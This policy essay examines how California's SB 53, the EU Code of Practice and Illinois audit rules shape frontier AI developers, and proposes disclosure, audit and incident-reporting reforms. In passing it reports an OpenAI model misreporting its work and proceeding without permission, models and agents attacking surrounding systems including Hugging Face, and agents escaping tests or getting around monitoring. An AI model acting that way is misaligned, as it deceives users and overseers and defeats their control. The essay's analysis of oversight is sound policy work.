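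OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case from the September training pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds depend on a model's capabilities, not on how often it deceives users, so a result like this would not trigger one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers would want an agent that misreports its work.

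Publication may have influenced the decision indirectly. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and published a test in which GPT-5.6 tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. A system card for GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have had to report that the newer model was less aligned, which would have been embarrassing. But neither Jain nor Altman gave this as a reason in the remarks the newsletter reports.

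### Why the law's effect is hard to isolate

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that many developers already followed. The law might therefore work mainly by stopping developers from abandoning those practices. Researchers would find this effect hard to detect, because developers would continue doing what they did before the law.

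Many of the documents also serve several jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. Its highest tier for cyber risk uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The limits on Astra could therefore help OpenAI comply with Californian law, follow the European code and keep a voluntary promise.

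SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was still responding to the attack in August when it found that Astra might be Critical. That same month, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, and California announced its investigation. Any change OpenAI made in August therefore has several possible causes.

The most visible effect of SB 53 so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate compliance documents. Neither company has publicly attributed the decisions described here to the threat of a penalty under the law. Karnofsky thinks staff work towards published goals because missing them would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against staff in performance reviews.

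### Which studies could separate the causes?

The states' different start dates give researchers little help in measuring the laws' effects. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later. The fracking researchers could compare states because each well was in only one of them. But a large AI developer usually offers the same model in California, New York and Illinois, so the firms that New York and Illinois will regulate are mostly the ones California regulates already. Researchers could still check whether developers complete overdue tests shortly before their first Illinois audit. If they do, that would suggest audits matter, but researchers would have no similar group of unaudited firms to help rule out other causes.

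SB 53's $500 million revenue line offers another comparison. Developers just above it must publish a framework, while those just below it need not, even if they train equally large models. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a difference in their conduct could be due to the law, but there are too few firms to tell easily. Suppose there are two on each side of the line, and only the two above it test their internal models for sabotage. If the law made no difference and exactly two of the four would have run the tests anyway, those two could be any of six pairs, so chance alone would produce this result 17 percent of the time. With three firms on each side, the chance falls to 1 in 20, the usual limit for statistical significance, but only if every firm above the line runs the tests and none below it does.

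Zhu had the same difficulty, with only eight revisions to compare. Developers left 70 percent of material changes unannounced or only partly announced when they described a revision in prose, compared with 61 percent when they listed the changes. A gap that large would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time.

For each model, researchers could also list what the developer had promised in its framework before release, then check whether the system card reports that the developer did it. This could show whether developers keep more of their promises after a law takes effect. But a developer can raise the share it keeps by deleting promises. If it keeps 30 of 40 and then deletes eight of the ten it was breaking, its rate rises from 75 percent to 94 percent (30 of 32), although its conduct hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore keep checking the original 40 commitments as well as the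 current ones. They would still be relying on the developer's own account of what it did, and they could not tell whether it would have done the same without a framework.

Interviews and court records are the best way to learn why a developer acted. Researchers could ask staff which decisions they changed because of the framework, and whether an unpublished policy would have had the same effect. Staff may misremember or want to make their employer look good, so documents from the time would be more reliable. State lawsuits against OpenAI could produce such documents. A message showing that a manager delayed a release because the framework required another test would be strong evidence that the framework mattered, while a message about the risk of a penalty would be evidence that the law mattered. But lawsuits mostly uncover records from companies accused of wrongdoing, so they would reveal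 little about how often frameworks prevent problems at other companies.

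## Which changes to the rules does the evidence support?

Mandated disclosure worked best in other industries when readers could compare firms, someone able to understand the information read it, that reader had power over the firm, outsiders could check the facts, and firms could improve cheaply. The table shows how far three sets of rules for AI developers meet these conditions.

| Condition | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois's SB 315 |
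|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable measure | Unmet: each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests | Partly met: companies assess the same four risks but define their own risk tiers | Unmet: it has the same ten topics as SB 53 and no common measure |
| Capable reader | Partly met: specialists read the public text, but the law doesn't require AI expertise at the office that gets the confidential reports | Met: the AI Office employs technology specialists and receives full frameworks | Partly met: auditors need technical expertise, but state offices get only redacted audit reports |
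| Power to respond | Partly met: the attorney general can seek $1 million per violation but can't use the Act to order a better safeguard | Met: under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information and fine a company 3 percent of turnover | Partly met: penalties rise to $3 million, but the state has no power under the law to order a better safeguard |
| Outside check | Unmet: developers must describe how they use assessors but don't have to use any | Partly met: the Code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions | Partly met: yearly audits from 2028 will check compliance, not whether the thresholds are safe |
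| Cheap improvement | Partly met: an extra test is cheap, but a delayed release isn't | Partly met: delays cost as much, but large fines make them more worthwhile | Partly met: a week's delay can cost more than the maximum penalty |

No study has tested these conditions one at a time, and disclosure can work without meeting all of them. For example, fracking disclosure forms did not measure pollution, but anyone could test nearby streams. The table is therefore more useful for finding weak points in the rules than for scoring them.

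### A common format with a few numbers

A regulator could require every developer to report the same few numbers on a short form. Readers could compare mines by their citation counts and Chilean foods by whether they exceeded a sugar limit, whereas many companies complied with the conflict-minerals rule by saying they did not know where their minerals came from. The numbers below would describe the developer's conduct, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

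| Possible number | What it would show | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Days between a model's first internal use and its full risk assessment | Whether staff relied on the model before anyone had assessed it | Call the early version a different model |
| Days outside testers spent on the model | How much outside scrutiny it received | Hire inexperienced testers |
| Times a model escaped its test environment or got around monitoring | How often containment failed | Monitor less |
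| Share of promised tests finished before release | Whether the developer followed its plan | Promise fewer tests |

An auditor could check most of these numbers against the developer's records. Illinois will also require large developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in machine-readable form, but software can't usefully compare two developers' summaries if they report different things.

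The case against a prescriptive format is that it could lock in immature methods. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Suppose California had made every developer report its score on one quick biology test. Once all the leading models passed, the score would no longer distinguish them, but developers would still have to run the test. Some methods may have been inadequate from the start. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural assurance, which relies on how a model behaves in tests, can't verify the safety claims governments now ask for.

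Tests change, which is a strong argument against prescribing particular ones. It is a weaker argument against asking when a test took place or how long outsiders had access, because those questions will still make sense when the tests change. A disclosure form could also leave space for developers to explain new methods, and a regulator could revise it every year. New York is better placed to try this than California, because its new office can add publication requirements by writing rules, while California would probably need a new law.

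### A list of every material change

If the law required the complete list of material changes that Zhu proposes, developers could also mark whether each commitment had become stronger, weaker or simply different. For Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, one entry might have read, "The AI research threshold is less precise because we removed the example of a doubling."

Zhu's finding that developers fully announced only about a third of their material changes supports this reform. So does the evidence that investors overlooked changes in annual reports for months.

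The law could adopt Zhu's definition of a material change, which the language models that checked the study applied consistently. This would reduce disagreement about which changes are material, a problem developers could raise as an objection. The models disagreed much more about whether the developer had announced a change, probably because a vague sentence in an announcement can seem to cover almost anything. A list of changes would remove much of that ambiguity.

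A redline takes less work to produce and shows every edit, but it doesn't show when a promise has moved to another document. The developer should publish both the redline and the list, and the list should cover all of its safety frameworks together.

California could also require 30 days' notice before a weaker commitment takes effect, while letting developers strengthen commitments immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. Advance notice would give officials and critics time to respond, although a determined developer could still weaken its commitments. There is no direct evidence for advance notice, but fracking disclosure had larger effects in states with shorter reporting deadlines.

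### Independent audits

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for a developer to claim falsely that it follows its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's rules bar the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar fees that depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods, report any material departures from the law, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

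But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that tested a way to reduce this problem. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

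Illinois could similarly assign auditors and pay them from fees it collects from developers. AI risk is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors in both fields have much the same incentive to please their clients.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI auditors have no licensing requirements, certification criteria or widely recognised oversight standards. Their audits could therefore be unreliable, like New York's restaurant inspections, which were so inconsistent that the scores gave diners little information.

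California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a public register where AI auditors enrol with the state and people can report misconduct. A register could help developers and officials avoid bad auditors, but enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. The state would also need a test of competence or a second team to repeat some of the checks.

The shortage of standards is a better reason to start with narrow audits than to have none. An auditor can use records and interviews to find out whether a promised test took place, even without a settled science of AI safety. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so the first audits won't require many auditors. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and US state rules, suggests that American audits also use the report the EU Code requires on each model as their main file, to reduce duplication.

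A compliance audit is useful only if the framework contains specific promises. If a developer promised to "consider" extra safeguards and held one meeting about them, the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied. Audits could also encourage developers to write vaguer promises. Facebook's experience is another reason for caution, because the outside assessments it had to pay for after 2012 did not prevent the violations the FTC alleged in 2019.

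Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, predicted that audit requirements could come back under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### Letters that ask for specifics

An AI regulator could copy the SEC's practice of writing to companies about unclear passages in their disclosures. It might ask Google DeepMind which years it uses to calculate "historical rates" of progress, how large an increase would be "substantial", and who decides. If the regulator published the questions and answers, other developers could see what it expected and might revise their own frameworks, as companies revised their risk factor disclosures after the SEC questioned an industry leader.

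A letter could also settle an ambiguity before it matters. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in January 2026 when a "High" cybersecurity rating requires extra safeguards, the company would have had to commit to an answer before its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex.

SEC letters did not stop annual reports from filling with boilerplate, so AI developers might also learn to write replies that satisfy the regulator without revealing much. But the SEC reviews thousands of companies, while SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight, so a small team could read every framework closely and follow up on evasive answers.

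The EU AI Office can demand information about frameworks. SB 53 doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services that power, so the legislature would have to add it. New York's law may be easier to enforce against vague frameworks because it requires them to "describe in detail" how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

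### How detailed should a framework be?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Its advice may have some influence in the state government because one of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

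In their account, SB 53 exists partly to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. This suggests that a commitment is detailed enough if later events could show that the developer had broken it. "We monitor our internal agents" would rarely meet this standard, but "A person reviews every alert from an internal agent within 24 hours" would, because an auditor could find an alert that nobody had reviewed. More technical detail may help an auditor but would add little for most public readers.

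Some of that detail would be risky to publish. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The best-supported solution is to give regulators the full text and publish a shorter version, since disclosure of fracking chemicals appears to have reduced pollution even though operators could keep some ingredients secret.

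The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office their full frameworks but often lets them publish nothing. In California, developers must publish their frameworks but don't have to show the state the parts they redact. California could keep requiring developers to publish and, like the EU, also require them to give regulators the full text.

#### What should stay secret?

SB 53 allows redactions for both trade secrets and public safety, but the two need different rules. Leaking a trade secret mainly harms the developer, while leaking a method of attack endangers everyone. Disclosing a trade secret can also become harmless after a year or two, so permission to redact it could expire unless the developer justifies it again. Details of an attack should stay redacted for as long as the attack works.

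Suppose a developer publishes this passage:

> Two outside teams each spent 30 days trying to make the model help with biological weapons. They succeeded in 3 of 400 attempts, using **[redacted: successful methods; public safety]**. We do not release a model if they succeed more than 5 times. Our filter relies on **[redacted: design; trade secret]**. We repeat the test every **[redacted: interval; trade secret]**.

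A public reader can still check whether the result was within the developer's limit, compare both numbers with last year's, and ask the outside teams whether they did the work. But the reader can't judge how difficult the 400 attempts were, or how easily an attacker could find the successful methods.

| Hidden detail | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Successful methods | The auditor and a few security-cleared specialists at the regulator; other developers in confidence if their models have the same weakness | They can judge how serious the weakness is and help fix it |
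| Filter design | The auditor and the regulator | They can check it without giving it to a rival |
| Interval between tests | Everyone | It has little value to a rival or an attacker |

The label on the third redaction is useful because readers can see from it that the reason given is weak, even without knowing the interval. Regulators should be able to reject such a redaction and order the developer to publish the redacted text.

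Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, and they will check compliance with the law, including its rule that redactions must be necessary. They may therefore be the first outsiders to check routinely whether developers redact too much. But they will have no power to overrule a redaction, and the officials who enforce the law will see less than the auditors do. The law's text allows developers to redact the copies of audit reports they give the state, even when officials ask for them, although the National Law Review says the state will receive full reports.

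A regulator's files could also be stolen, and a record of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises, without taking notes or copies. Regulators could inspect the most dangerous details the same way and keep only a record of what they checked.

### Reports triggered by events

Evidence from data breach notices and mine danger notices supports requiring prompt reports of specific events. These reports leave less room for vague language than general descriptions of policies do.

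Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. But Illinois uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the shorter deadline doesn't help with events outside that definition.

The definition should also cover near misses, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers or escaping a test environment. Singer and colleagues similarly want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Developers could report the most serious events individually and the minor ones as a quarterly total. If they reported every event individually, officials could struggle to find the important reports, a problem critics saw in the mine rule.

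At least part of each report of a serious incident should become public, because fear of embarrassment seems to have been one reason breach notices worked. California's reports are confidential, although the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A short public notice could name the developer and describe the incident and the harm. The regulator could delay any notice that would reveal a security flaw until the developer had fixed the flaw.

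Developers might respond to the publication of incident totals by looking for fewer incidents. Suppose one company monitors all its agents and finds 80 escapes, while another monitors a tenth of its agents and finds eight. The totals would make the careful company look ten times worse, even if its agents escaped no more often. Developers should therefore have to report how much they monitor, and the law should set a minimum. OpenAI has asked for a monitoring requirement, which suggests that at least one large developer would accept this.

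### Would binding safety standards work better?

Every reform discussed so far would still let developers choose most of their own safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this makes SB 53 inadequate as a national standard. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about a catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it would still have described its approach. If it discovered a serious danger in a released model, SB 53 would require it to act only if its own framework did.

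The group proposes independent verification, minimum standards that an agency can update, and emergency powers for the federal government. It praised New York's original RAISE Act for banning releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but the state has since replaced the original duties.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion. It rates SB 53 against ten principles and finds it partly aligned with three, vague on five and silent on two. Some of the low scores are for subjects outside SB 53's intended scope, such as rights over training data. But the analysis also identifies more relevant gaps, including that SB 53 has no ban on unsafe releases, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047.

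The research on disclosure supports these critics on one important point. Even where disclosure reduced harm, the effect was usually modest. It reduced injuries at mines by about 13 percent, for example, and identity theft from data breaches by 6 percent. Such reductions are valuable when a harm happens thousands of times a year, but they would be poor protection against a single catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

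Deciding what to require is difficult. A law that bans "unreasonable" risk leaves a court to decide what is reasonable, and one that sets a precise limit on a model's capabilities depends on tests that may be unreliable. Anthropic has already run into this second problem with its biology tests, which were inconclusive.

Legislators can require some precautions without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is or agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk. They could make developers isolate agents during hazardous tests, monitor them, and keep the ability to shut them down. These precautions would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack.

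Congress faces a choice between the approaches in two bills introduced in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Disclosure would still be useful under the AI Kill Switch Act because officials would need reliable information to decide when to give such an order.
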